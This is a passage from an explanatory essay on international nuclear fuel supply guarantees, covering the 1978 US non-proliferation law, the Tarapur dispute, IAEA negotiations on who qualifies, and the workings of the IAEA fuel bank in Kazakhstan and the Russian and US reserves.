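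Congress wrote those conditions into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. The act required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive or "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities instead of only the plants that use imported material. Buyers also needed American consent to reprocess, enrich or transfer what they had bought, and had to promise not to use it in any explosion. The president had to renegotiate existing agreements to include these terms. Meanwhile, the NRC would apply most of them to each export licence immediately, and the full-scope condition after 18 to 24 months. A country with a signed agreement and a signed contract could therefore be refused a licence for not meeting a condition that was in neither document.

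The same Act declared that the United States should assure an adequate supply of fuel to countries with effective non-proliferation policies, as GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) points out. Clear rules could have made supply more predictable for those countries. But the president could waive the full-scope condition and Congress could overrule him, so buyers that did not meet the condition could not predict whether they would be supplied. Neff and Jacoby observed that these buyers included those whose confidence mattered most for non-proliferation. The first interruption, however, affected allies in Euratom, whose shipments stopped for three or four months in 1978 until Euratom agreed to open negotiations.

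### Tarapur

India's power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, shows what happened to a customer that refused the new terms. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States had promised to fuel the station's two American-built reactors for thirty years, and India had promised to use only American fuel in them. India accepted safeguards at Tarapur but not at all of its other plants, and it would not join the NPT.

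Opponents began contesting the sales in 1976, when three American environmental and scientific groups tried to block a fuel licence. The NRC granted it with one commissioner dissenting. After the 1978 Act, the commission sent another application to the president instead of approving it. According to an NRC paper, Joseph Nye, then a senior State Department official, told Congress at the time that full safeguards within two years would be a condition of any later supply.

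India asked for 19.8 tonnes of fuel in September 1978 and for a similar amount a year later. The US administration held up both requests while it pressed for wider safeguards. India did not agree to them, but in May 1980 the administration decided to license the sales. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980), a State Department official said a major reason was the desire for closer ties with India because of the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran.

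The State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed about whether the transition period still protected the two requests. The State Department argued that it did, because India had applied before 10 September 1979 and could reasonably have expected its licences before 10 March 1980. The Commission replied that Congress had intended a "guillotine" that ended the protection on 10 March, however long officials had taken to process the requests. It voted 5–0 against the sale.

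Carter overruled the commission. In a message to Congress that ThePrint quotes, he argued that if the United States refused, India could claim that the Americans had broken the agreement and that it was now free to reprocess the fuel they had already supplied. Spent fuel from Tarapur contained plutonium, which the United States badly wanted to keep under control, so India had leverage that few buyers have had.

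The House of Representatives voted 299–98 to block the shipment of nuclear fuel to India (League of Conservation Voters, *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India*, 1980). The Senate also had to agree, but the resolution failed there by 46 votes to 48 (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Proliferation*, 1980). It would have passed if two senators had switched sides.

That reprieve was temporary. India applied for another 19.9 tonnes in September 1981, and more than five years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1986) told the applicant that the State Department had recommended a refusal. By then France had taken over as supplier. According to *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, a paper for the American Historical Association, the United States chose France in late 1979 because it wanted a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet. France could agree more easily because it did not insist on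 full-scope safeguards. It supplied Tarapur for ten years, which Business India (1993) describes as the way the United States avoided a confrontation over the spent fuel. China and later Russia supplied the fuel after that.

Both reactors were still operating in the 2010s. But Tarapur is weak evidence on whether a buyer can find another supplier against the first supplier's wishes, because Washington helped arrange the replacement. Washington helped partly because India could retaliate, and a buyer that had sent its spent fuel abroad would have had less bargaining power.

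### Customers leave

European customers had less to fear from the Act than India did, but some began to cancel American contracts. Shea (1979), in *Staff Meetings with Euratom and DOE Representatives*, told the NRC's commissioners that foreign customers had ended eight enrichment contracts since 1 June 1978. Euratom had given "security of supply" as the reason for the latest three. Two weeks later Voigt listed only seven foreign terminations, six German and one Spanish. The eighth was probably an American customer's contract on the Energy Department's list, for a planned reactor on Long Island.

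Voigt estimated the lost business at about $1bn. His department still had 129 foreign contracts worth $13bn, so most customers had stayed, but it feared that more would leave.

One of the German cancellations shows what worried the customers. In 1971 the electricity company Badenwerk contracted for American enrichment for its Philippsburg 2 reactor. It later decided to build a larger reactor and asked for more fuel, but the AEC had no capacity left to sell. Badenwerk cancelled the contract in February 1979. Its representatives came to Washington and said that they liked the product, the deliveries, the contract and the price, but doubted that they could get an export licence because any of five parts of the US government could hold up the fuel. They also said that a political change that affected licences amounted to a breach of contract. Badenwerk bought from Urenco and the Soviet Union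 instead.

These customers paid more after the change. The American price was $88.65 per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment, and Voigt thought his European competitors charged $20 to $30 more. But the German customers also wanted to use the spare capacity in Europe's new plants, and Shea reports that Euratom representatives gave this as the main reason for the cancellations. Voigt accepted that the West German government had pressed its electricity companies to buy from Urenco. We cannot tell how much of the higher price customers paid for security and how much they paid to support a national industry. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* found little evidence in 1980 that American exporters had lost sales because of the Act itself, although customers complained about the delays.

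Voigt proposed to address the licence problem by having the NRC grant export licences for five years at a time, to match a new contract under which customers made firm commitments five years ahead. Deliveries usually began six to ten years after a customer signed, so reassuring a customer from the time it signed would have required the government to commit itself 11 to 15 years in advance. The commission's staff said they could not promise licences so early.

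### Did unreliable supply spread enrichment?

The events of 1974–78 are weak evidence for the claim, often made by supporters of fuel guarantees, that countries build enrichment plants because suppliers have let them down. European countries were already developing alternatives before the AEC closed its order books. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty that set up Urenco in 1970, and European customers began to buy Soviet enrichment the same year. France and its partners chartered Eurodif, the other large European venture, in 1972.

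Neff and Jacoby trace the European plans back to 1968 and attribute them to commercial rivalry. European companies had started to compete with American ones for reactor orders, and they probably saw a disadvantage in depending on their competitors' government for fuel. In 1971 the United States offered to share enrichment technology, but it insisted on protecting its own sales, which increased the Europeans' suspicion. The Europeans therefore had a reason to leave their American supplier that neither a perfect record nor a more reliable promise would have removed.

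The later shocks may still have helped the new plants grow. Neff and Jacoby think the closure encouraged customers to commit to European and Soviet suppliers, as GAO had warned in 1975 that it might. The cancellations of 1978–79 then moved orders to Urenco and Eurodif, but their plants already existed. In June 1974, West Germany and France were still trying to buy American enrichment for a total of 18 reactors, although both were partners in European ventures. They wanted several sources, and the closure removed one they had hoped to keep.

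Brazil is a harder case. The AEC put two planned Brazilian reactors, Angra 2 and Angra 3, on its list for conditional contracts, which gave Brazil good reason to doubt that it would get American fuel. Less than a year later, in June 1975, Brazil signed a contract with West Germany for up to eight reactors, an enrichment plant, a fuel factory and a pilot reprocessing plant. This order of events fits the claim that doubt about American fuel led Brazil to sign the German contract.

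Other evidence suggests that Brazil wanted more than fuel. It had not joined the NPT, and it maintained that the German deal's safeguards did not limit its future access to "nuclear devices". It still wanted its own plant even though it had arranged to buy enriched uranium from Urenco starting in 1981. West Germany wanted to sell reactors and was willing to include technology that the United States refused to export. GAO found that US restrictions on enrichment technology and reprocessing had contributed to US companies losing reactor orders in Brazil and Iran. The closure may have strengthened Brazil's case for self-sufficiency, but a firm fuel contract alone would probably not have stopped the deal.

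Enrichment also spread more slowly than Washington had feared. GAO's *Implementation and Impact of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978* (1981) reported less demand for enrichment and reprocessing technology than officials had expected. American influence had declined anyway. GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (November 1980) called reliance on US enrichment as a non-proliferation tool "an outdated idea", because customers could now buy elsewhere. The dispute over Urenco's sales to Brazil suggests that switching suppliers would not always free customers from political conditions. The Dutch parliament wanted tighter controls on the plutonium that the fuel would produce, but Britain and West Germany were reluctant to impose them.

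### Why no reactor shut down

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, doubts that buyers face much risk of losing their fuel supply. *Multilateral Nuclear Fuel Supply Guarantees and Spent Fuel Management* (Goldschmidt 2009) states that no country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force has ever had to shut a nuclear power plant because someone denied it fuel. The events of the 1970s are consistent with this. Even the Canadian embargo, which kept contracted uranium from several large buyers at once, did not shut down a reactor.

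The long buffer explains much of that record. Neff and Jacoby estimated that most of the main nuclear countries could have kept their reactors running for three to six years without new uranium, and for up to several years without new enrichment. Countries with small programmes had less time. The Canadian dispute ended well within these limits, so it is weak evidence about what would happen in a dispute that lasted ten years, or in one that stopped finished fuel assemblies, which are harder for an operator to replace.

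Goldschmidt's claim also leaves out India, which had no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Leaving it out is reasonable if the question is whether countries that follow the rules get their fuel. But some suppliers changed the rules during the 1970s, and a buyer could comply with the new rules by conceding what the supplier asked. Japan did this and kept its reactors running, but it gave up some control over its own fuel.

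A count of shutdowns also leaves out smaller losses. In March 1979 the head of Euratom's supply agency told the NRC's staff that licence delays had not yet seriously endangered any reactor but had disrupted factories, raised costs and led to layoffs. The count also leaves out reactors that nobody ordered because the fuel supply looked uncertain. Goldschmidt himself recalls that many electricity companies had not forgotten the years when their only enrichment supplier refused new orders or imposed harsh terms. In 1980, although the reactors were still running, the IAEA's board set up a committee to restore confidence in supply.

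## Who qualifies for guaranteed fuel, and who decides

The export disputes of the 1970s convinced many governments that fuel buyers needed some protection when a supplier changed its rules, but it took governments thirty years to approve any. They disagreed chiefly about eligibility criteria, the conditions a buyer must meet, and about who should decide whether a political cut-off had occurred. Engineering and money were not the main difficulties, because the industry routinely stores enriched uranium and donors pledged enough for an international fuel bank before the IAEA's board approved one.

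The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by experts from 26 countries, reviewed five international efforts between 1975 and 1987 to share or guarantee nuclear fuel services. It concluded that they failed mainly because the parties could not agree on which non-proliferation commitments a state must make to take part. It also blamed weak economic incentives and a slowdown in reactor building, which made the spread of sensitive nuclear plants seem a less urgent problem. But disagreement over eligibility resumed as soon as interest in guarantees revived in 2003.

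### The study of 1977–80

In October 1977 the United States brought 40 countries to Washington to organise the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), a study of how to make nuclear energy widely available without spreading weapons. According to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, 66 countries eventually took part, and their experts held 134 working-group meetings. The participants agreed at the outset that INFCE was a technical study, not a negotiation, and that its results would not be binding. This probably made it easier for suppliers and buyers to take part while they were still arguing over contracts.

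One of the eight working groups, which studied long-term supply, found that buyers could usually cope with short commercial failures by holding stocks or by borrowing and swapping fuel. Buyers worried more about government intervention. The few interruptions that had occurred had caused delay and expense but no loss of electricity. Still, buyers strongly objected when a supplier applied new rules to contracts it had already signed, and argued that if suppliers could do this, buyers could too.

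The group discussed several remedies. Governments could include in their agreements a procedure for updating non-proliferation conditions, and promise not to interfere with deliveries for a reasonable period while they negotiated. Such a promise might have kept American fuel deliveries to Euratom going in 1978. The group also outlined an international fuel bank for states that had kept their non-proliferation commitments but whose supplier had defaulted.

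A bank of this kind would have to act quickly, so the working group wanted it to release fuel automatically when criteria fixed in advance were met. The group also wanted to spare the buyer most of the approvals that suppliers normally required, but it wanted the bank to take full account of suppliers' non-proliferation concerns. These aims are hard to combine because suppliers cannot judge each case on its merits if release is automatic. The group accepted that governments were unlikely to give up the power to intervene.

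It left the conflict unresolved, setting aside membership, voting power, terms of access and dispute settlement as "highly political in content" and outside the study's scope. These matters would have determined whether a bank ever released any fuel. The final conference received all the reports in February 1980 without a recorded dissent, which would have been much less likely if the reports had defined who qualified.

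### The Committee on Assurances of Supply

In June 1980, the IAEA's board gave the political questions to a new Committee on Assurances of Supply. It asked the committee how governments could make nuclear supplies more predictable over the long term, in keeping with "mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation", and what role the IAEA should play. About 50 states sent representatives, according to the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982).

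The members agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. This made sense because a guarantee is worth little if the main suppliers reject it or the buyers don't trust it. But it also gave each side something close to a veto.

The committee's members could not readily agree even on what to discuss. The committee drew up eight agenda headings, and members could list topics under them without the others having to accept the topics or their wording. It began with the principles of nuclear cooperation and emergency back-up mechanisms, and set up a working group on each. Yugoslavia submitted a paper on how a back-up mechanism might work, and the IAEA's staff described four possible versions. After its fifth session, in April 1982, the committee reported good prospects for a consensus document on principles.

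Three years and eleven sessions later, it was still working from a draft. The May 1985 text, reprinted in the IAEA's expert report, contains twelve principles, several of which address complaints from the 1970s. Under the draft, states should change their agreements only by mutual consent, through a procedure agreed in advance. Suppliers should use prior consent rights as both parties originally understood them, and an international mechanism should help in emergencies. A supplier that followed these principles could not have applied the conditions of the 1978 US Act to existing agreements without the buyer's consent.

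The draft was much looser about who would qualify. A buyer had to make an internationally binding commitment and accept IAEA safeguards, but each state had "the sovereign right to decide how to make such a commitment", whether by joining the NPT or simply declaring a national policy. The draft did not explicitly require safeguards at all of a country's nuclear plants, so India could have argued that it qualified. The American government could hardly have guaranteed fuel on those terms without asking Congress to change the 1978 Act.

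Even the word "non-proliferation" needed a paragraph of explanation. All members wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but those that had signed a treaty understood the term as their treaty defined it. The IAEA's staff noted that some delegations, which they did not name, had reservations about parts of the draft. The committee's work ended in 1987 without a consensus. After seven years of preparation, a United Nations conference on nuclear cooperation also failed to reach specific conclusions that year.

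### Three steps and a dozen proposals

When ElBaradei reopened the subject in 2003, he wanted more than a fuel bank. He later set out three steps. Governments would first set up a system to assure the supply of fuel and, if necessary, reactors. They would then put all new enrichment and reprocessing under multilateral control, and finally convert existing national plants as well. Countries that already had plants could keep them under national control until the third step, but newcomers would lose the option of national plants at the second. A government that wanted to keep this option therefore had reason to be wary of even the first step.

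The experts whom ElBaradei appointed in 2004 thought a compulsory system was unlikely any time soon. They expected states without nuclear weapons to accept one only if it applied to everybody and the nuclear-weapon states took further steps towards disarmament. For the time being, they favoured voluntary guarantees. A buyer would have to accept comprehensive safeguards and the optional Additional Protocol, and renounce building and operating enrichment or reprocessing plants, at least for as long as its supply contract lasted. The experts did not settle how much research a buyer could still do.

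Renunciation for the length of a contract may differ little in practice from permanent renunciation, because a country that imports fuel throughout a reactor's life will need one contract after another.

About a dozen proposals followed, nearly all from countries or companies that sold nuclear fuel or might do so. Yudin names a plan by Gulf states as the only one from non-suppliers, but Austria, which sells no nuclear fuel, also made one. Several early proposals required buyers to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. President Bush's 2004 plan had this condition, and at some stage so did a joint plan by six governments, a proposal from the World Nuclear Association and the American Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. The association announced in March 2009 that it had dropped the condition. Yudin believed this left the six-government plan as the only one that still included it, but the International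 Peace Institute reported in 2010 that a planned American fuel reserve would also be open only to states that gave up both technologies.

### The board meeting of June 2009

In June 2009 the IAEA's board considered three proposals: a fuel bank owned by the IAEA, a fuel reserve in Russia, and a German plan for an enrichment plant on internationally administered territory. ElBaradei wanted to develop the fuel bank and the reserve further, but several non-supplier states blocked him. The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, said it was too early to make any decision or even to accept donors' money. It also wanted the IAEA's full membership to take any later decision by consensus, which would have revived the difficulty that had held up the earlier committee.

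Yudin reprints the coalition's statement, along with a talk that Leslie Gumbi, South Africa's ambassador in Vienna, gave three months earlier on the views of non-supplier states. The coalition and Gumbi both insisted on every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy, which Gumbi based on Article IV of the NPT. The papers on the IAEA bank and the Russian reserve had already stated that a buyer could keep developing its own fuel plants, but the coalition still objected to any scheme that discouraged states from doing so. Better drafting could not have met this objection, because one of the suppliers' main aims was to discourage new enrichment plants.

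Gumbi also reported the suspicion that suppliers wanted to protect a cartel. He quoted two analysts who asked why a few countries should keep the business if it was profitable, and why they were so keen on it if it was not. Four companies then had about 97% of the international enrichment market. Yudin answered that existing and planned plants could meet demand for two decades, so new ones would make little economic sense. Sufficient capacity does not help a buyer that expects several suppliers to act together for political reasons. The cartel complaint is more persuasive against plans that required buyers to give up enrichment than against a fuel bank, which leaves the number of sellers unchanged.

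Non-suppliers also rejected new conditions. The draft rules disqualified any state that was the subject of a specific safeguards report before the board. The coalition objected that some of these reports merely responded to allegations, while others involved requests that went beyond what the law required. A government could therefore meet all its legal duties and still lose its claim to fuel.

The objectors did not want looser rules on everything, however. One concern Gumbi listed was that the proposals generally did not mention NPT membership or comprehensive safeguards. Countries that had accepted both presumably saw no reason to offer the same guarantee to countries that had not.

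The coalition's practical objections are harder to answer. A state that stops supplies can blame a technical or commercial problem, so the trigger is never met. Such claims are hard to settle, as the dispute between EURODIF and Iran had already shown. The state can also use its influence within the IAEA to block the release of fuel.

### The vote of November 2009

The board can decide most matters by simple majority, and it approved the Russian reserve that way in November 2009. Eight of the 35 members voted against and three abstained, so at most 24 were in favour. Russia had offered to pay for the reserve, and the Group of 77 had acknowledged in June that this proposal might cost the IAEA less than the others. The board approved the IAEA's own bank in December 2010. In March 2011 it approved Britain's "enrichment bond", under which a supplier's government promises not to withhold an export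 licence.

Voting let the board act where the earlier committee had stalled, but the sceptics still influenced the terms. Harvey points out in *From Theory to Reality* that 14 board members belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 countries that still called the issue "premature" in 2010. Sceptical board members made sure that buyers would not have to accept more than the comprehensive safeguards the NPT already required. Britain had wanted buyers to adopt the Additional Protocol as well, but the approved version of its bond left that out. Harvey thinks this was probably partly because the protocol was optional and countries such as Egypt did not want to be pressed into joining it.

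The IAEA bank's safeguards condition became stricter. In 2009, according to the International Peace Institute paper's source, the condition was a safeguards agreement covering only the uranium that the bank supplied. The approved version required comprehensive safeguards, which excluded countries that opened some plants to inspectors and kept others closed. This partly addressed Gumbi's concern.

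Suppliers accepted these terms partly for their own reasons. Harvey argues that a guarantee open to many states gives more of them a reason to rely on the market, so its sponsors had little to gain by antagonising possible users. They also kept some control over the fuel. A buyer from either stock must use the fuel only to generate electricity and must promise not to enrich it further or reprocess it after use, but can still build a plant to enrich other uranium.

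### Three sets of rules

The IAEA bank and the Russian reserve have almost the same criteria, while the American reserve is under national control.

| | IAEA bank | Russian reserve | US reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards status | Comprehensive safeguards; Additional Protocol not required | Comprehensive safeguards in a state without nuclear weapons; Additional Protocol not required | Comprehensive safeguards under the 1978 export law, unless the president waives the rule |
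| Open compliance questions | IAEA has found no diversion of declared material; no safeguards issue is before the board | Same as for the IAEA bank | US government judges |
| Must the buyer forgo enrichment? | No | No | Yes, and reprocessing |
| Who certifies a political cut-off? | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General | US government |
| Who takes the final decision? | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General, who then asks Russia to release the fuel | US government |

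For the US reserve, only the requirement to forgo enrichment and reprocessing is explicit. The other entries are inferred from US export law and the government's control of the stock.

Neither of the two fuel stocks approved by the IAEA requires the buyer to prove that a supply disruption was politically motivated. The Russian reserve covers any disruption that is not technical or commercial, so the Director General, who heads the IAEA, can decide by ruling out those causes. For the IAEA bank, the buyer must also be unable to purchase fuel on the world market. The Director General can check this more easily than a government's intentions, but the buyer may first have to be turned down by every other seller.

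### A request during a safeguards inquiry

A hypothetical country has one power reactor, comprehensive safeguards and a laboratory that tests a few centrifuges. Inspectors have found traces of enriched uranium at a site the country never declared. Its government says the traces came from second-hand equipment, and the IAEA's board is considering the matter. The country then has a border dispute with its fuel supplier's government, which refuses an export licence, citing a "technical review". Other sellers decline to supply the fuel instead.

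Under the IAEA bank's rules, the country meets the safeguards requirement and may also pass the test on diversion, which concerns declared material. The Director General could conclude that the cut-off was political, despite the supposed technical review. But the request would still fail because the inquiry is before the board, however weak the evidence and even though the inquiry has nothing to do with the border dispute.

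Harvey sees the board as a safeguard against abuse because it could reject a spurious accusation by majority vote. That would help if the accusation were plainly false. Here, though, members would have to dismiss a question that inspectors had not yet answered, and the supplier and its allies might have seats on the board.

The Russian reserve would give the same result. If the board later closed the inquiry, the Director General could ask Russia to release the fuel, and Russia has agreed to provide the export licences. But if the reactor needed refuelling in 14 months and the inquiry took two years, the reactor could stand idle for ten months before the country was cleared. Neither scheme requires the Additional Protocol, but a country without it might take longer to be cleared because inspectors would have less access to undeclared sites.

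The American reserve would probably turn the country away because of its laboratory. If the country closed the laboratory and renounced enrichment, the US government would decide whether the inquiry mattered. That decision might depend on how much the government valued its relationship with the country, as President Carter's decision to approve the Tarapur fuel did in 1980. A friendly country with an open inquiry might therefore do better under national control than an unfriendly one with a clean record.

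### Strict rules and loose rules

The compliance test excludes some of the states that most fear a cut-off, because suspicions about a country's nuclear programme also damage its relations with suppliers. Its effect can be estimated with the earlier example of an invented buyer, for which self-supply costs an extra $100m a year. With an 80% chance that the guarantor will honour its promise, the buyer expects to lose $78m a year by importing, so it has no reason to build a plant. If there is also a 30% chance that a safeguards inquiry will be open when the cut-off comes, the chance of receiving guaranteed fuel falls to 56% and the expected loss rises to almost $100m, which removes nearly all the advantage of importing. At a 50% chance of an inquiry, the expected loss is $114m and the buyer should build.

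Building an enrichment plant may also make an inquiry more likely. A country that starts to enrich because it doubts the guarantee can attract suspicions that later disqualify it from using the guarantee.

Suppliers still have good reason to insist on some eligibility test. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a state with a hidden enrichment plant would gain a lot from a delivery of low-enriched uranium if it were willing to expel inspectors and keep the material. Governments that feared this would probably withhold their uranium or export licences, so a guarantee open to every state would have little fuel to deliver.

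Rules between these extremes are possible. The board could wait to disqualify a state until it had formally found that the state broke its safeguards agreement. This would protect countries facing unproven allegations, but it would also reward a guilty government for delaying the inspectors. Or the IAEA could arrange for a country under investigation to receive finished fuel assemblies, a few at a time and with closer inspection. Turning ceramic fuel back into the gas that centrifuges need takes extra work, which gives inspectors more time to notice. The coalition would probably have objected to the additional inspections, and suppliers would still have been giving a suspect state material it could eventually misuse.

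The approved rules work best for a country with a clean safeguards record and few close ties to supplier governments. It can qualify without giving up enrichment or getting a supplier government's approval, and it has more reason than most countries to want a second source of fuel.

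## How back-up contracts and fuel reserves work

The proposals of the 2000s had two ways to supply uranium to a buyer that met every condition. Other companies could promise in advance to take over the contract, or someone could buy enriched uranium and store it. A promise costs little until a buyer calls on it, but by then the companies or their governments may have changed their minds. Storing uranium means paying for it from the start, but it already exists when the buyer's supply is cut off.

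### Replacement suppliers

The nuclear industry published the most detailed plan for replacement suppliers in 2006. Under the version in the World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, updated in 2011, buyers would normally rely on the market. If a government stopped a delivery over a political dispute with the buyer's country, the other enrichment companies would jointly replace it. Governments would release stocks of enriched uranium only if those companies also failed to deliver.

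The companies would make this promise through a standard clause in their enrichment contracts. After a stoppage, the buyer or its supplier would notify the IAEA, which would check that the buyer was eligible and that the cause was political. The IAEA would then call on the other enrichers to supply the missing enrichment work in equal shares, on terms agreed beforehand. The plan entitles them to compensation for the stock or capacity they set aside, but does not specify who would pay.

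With equal shares, no company has to fill the whole order alone, but full delivery depends on every company and its government. Suppose one of the world's four enrichers drops out and each of the other three is 80% likely to deliver, independently of the others. The buyer has only a 51% chance of getting everything it ordered. If any one of the three could fill the whole order, the chance would be above 99%. The real difference would be smaller because governments often act together.

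The association therefore wanted two promises from governments. Supplier countries would promise to allow the exports once the IAEA had triggered the back-up, and all IAEA members would promise not to retaliate commercially or financially against the back-up suppliers. The second promise matters because a government can punish foreign firms for trading with a country it wants to isolate, as American sanctions on Iran showed in 2018. That promise would also be hard to get from a legislature that readily uses sanctions.

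Six governments with enrichment industries (France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States) proposed a similar arrangement a few weeks later. Suppliers would stand in for one another, and governments could back them with reserves of actual uranium or with "virtual" reserves, meaning a claim on uranium that somebody else would deliver when asked. Japan suggested adding a database of spare capacity at each stage from mining to fabrication, so that the IAEA could put a buyer who had lost its supply in touch with a seller. The database would save the buyer some time, but it would not oblige anyone to sell.

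Britain's proposed "enrichment bond" dealt directly with the export licence. A supplier's government would consent to the export in advance and promise not to stop its enrichment company from delivering, provided the IAEA found that the agreed conditions were met. Despite the name, the government mainly pledges its consent rather than money. The scheme needs no stockpile of fuel, and if it works, the buyer keeps its usual supplier.

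The industry's clause obliges companies to deliver, but they cannot do so if their governments refuse them licences. The British bond obliges the government to let its company deliver, which helps only if the company has spare capacity. A buyer would be best protected by having both the clause and a bond from each replacement supplier's government. Even then, a government that valued the cut-off highly enough could break its word and leave the buyer without fuel, though with a legal grievance.

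The IAEA lists four mechanisms for assuring supply: its own bank, the Russian and American reserves, and the British arrangement. It does not list the industry's joint clause, which would have needed all the main enrichers and their governments to agree at once, whereas Russia, for example, could set up a reserve largely on its own.

### How the IAEA got its uranium

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, offered the IAEA $50m towards a stock of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA would own. The offer depended on member states contributing another $100m, or uranium worth as much, and on the IAEA approving the stock. NTI left the location and the rules of access to the IAEA and its members. It originally set a deadline of 2008 for meeting the conditions, but the IAEA's board could not agree in time, and the Director General asked for extensions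 that ran to September 2011. Zoryana Vovchok, then an IAEA policy officer, describes the negotiations in a 2011 volume edited by Yudin.

Governments raised the money for the fuel bank before they agreed to set it up. The United States pledged about $50m, the United Arab Emirates $10m and Norway $5m, and the European Union promised a sum then worth about $32m. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, Kuwait's $10m met the fundraising target in March 2009. The board approved the bank 21 months later, on 3 December 2010. Donations came to about $150m. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* reports that Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, said this would also pay for the first ten years of operation.

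Vovchok explains that the IAEA's staff wanted the bank at an existing enrichment or fabrication plant, where workers could move the uranium to a new cylinder if an old one deteriorated. President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan had said in April 2009 that his country could host the bank, and it went to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in the east of the country.

Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015. Its text, in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), has detailed provisions to prevent the host from keeping the uranium. The IAEA owns the stock, and Kazakhstan's government, parliament and courts may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate it. Local staff and officials need the Director General's consent to access the uranium, except for regulatory inspections, the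 operator's normal duties and emergencies. The IAEA may add its own locks and seals.

Kazakhstan charges the IAEA one euro a year for storage and pays for the building, electricity and local staff. The IAEA pays for the uranium, its transport and any special equipment. The plant's operator is liable for any nuclear accident at the store.

The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years. It renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. That deadline was January 2026, so if neither side gave notice, the agreement will run until 2037. Before then, either side can end it only with the other's consent or because of a serious breach. A panel of three arbitrators settles disputes. The donors' money may run out sooner. If the ten years of operation it covers started when the first uranium arrived in 2019, the IAEA will need new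 funds from about 2029.

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also needed permission to move uranium through neighbouring countries. Russia signed a transit agreement in June 2015, as the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 32* reports, and China signed one in 2017. Orano of France and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, won the tender to supply the uranium. The first 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019 and the remaining 28 on 10 December, more than thirteen years after NTI's offer.

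### From request to shipment

If a state needs uranium from the bank, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The state tells the Director General that deliveries for a power reactor have been interrupted and that it cannot replace them on the market, from another government or in any other way.
2. The Director General checks this claim and the state's eligibility, and reports to the board on the procedure.
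3. The state signs a supply agreement that sets out the limits on how it may use the uranium, including a ban on passing it on without the IAEA's consent.
4. The state pays. Nuclear Engineering International describes the price as the prevailing market price, and Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, adds that the recipient bears the full cost of restocking the bank.
5. The IAEA gives Kazakhstan a list of what it will export at least 90 days ahead, and details of the transport and border crossing at least 30 days ahead. Kazakhstan's export bans and customs duties do not apply.
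6. The uranium travels through a transit country to a plant that can make it into fuel, and the IAEA buys replacement uranium.

The buyer is insured against an interruption in uranium supply but, by design, not against a high price. The World Nuclear Association had insisted that guarantors should not subsidise emergency supplies, because cheap uranium from a bank would undercut ordinary sellers. But a political crisis that stops one large supplier will probably raise the market price, so the buyer would pay most when it needed help.

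### The Russian and American reserves

Russia's reserve is at Angarsk in Siberia, in a warehouse owned by a multinational enrichment company that Russia controls. It was ready nine years before the IAEA's bank. Anton Khlopkov, a Russian analyst who wrote the other study in Yudin's 2011 volume, says this was because Russia already had the enrichment plant and paid all the costs itself. With the plant in place, Russia had spent only about $1m on construction by the end of 2010. In November 2010 it finished storing 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which the IAEA valued at roughly $250m.

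To use the reserve, the Director General notifies Russia, which must promptly issue the licences and deliver the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. The price is an average of published spot prices, and payment is due on the day of delivery. Ownership passes to the IAEA at the port and almost immediately to the buyer's country, which limits the IAEA's liability for an accident. The Director General needs no approval from the board, whose members might include the government that caused the cut-off. Russia and the IAEA then discuss how to refill the reserve.

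The two stocks look alike from a distance, but their legal terms differ.

| | IAEA bank | Russian reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Owner before delivery | IAEA | Russia |
| Permission to export | Exempt from Kazakhstan's export bans, with 90 days' notice | Russia has promised to issue licences on request |
| Ending the arrangement early | By mutual consent or after a serious breach | Either side, at any time, with a year's notice |
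| Disputes | Three arbitrators | Consultations between Russia and the IAEA |

Russia has committed itself only one year ahead, although a reactor can run for decades. The uranium also remains Russian property on Russian soil until it reaches the port, so the reserve offers little protection to a buyer in a dispute with Russia. It is more useful to a country in a dispute with Western suppliers, if shipping companies and fuel fabricators will handle Russian uranium.

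In 2005 the United States offered to dilute about 17 tonnes of surplus weapons uranium to reactor grade for a fuel reserve, which it announced in 2011 as the American Assured Fuel Supply. The American Nuclear Society's *Will the nuclear fuel bank open for business?* compares 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium with the 80 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium then planned for the IAEA's bank, and calls the American amount about a fifth of the IAEA's. This comparison greatly understates the American reserve because dilution multiplies the quantity. A tonne of uranium enriched to 90%, mixed with natural uranium, makes about 21 tonnes at 4.95%. The 17.4 tonnes could have made about 200 to 370 tonnes, depending on whether their average enrichment was 50% or 90%.

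The US government keeps control of the American uranium and can refuse an application without breaking an agreement with the IAEA. This may not be very reassuring to buyers that remember the 1970s.

### How much fuel the bank holds

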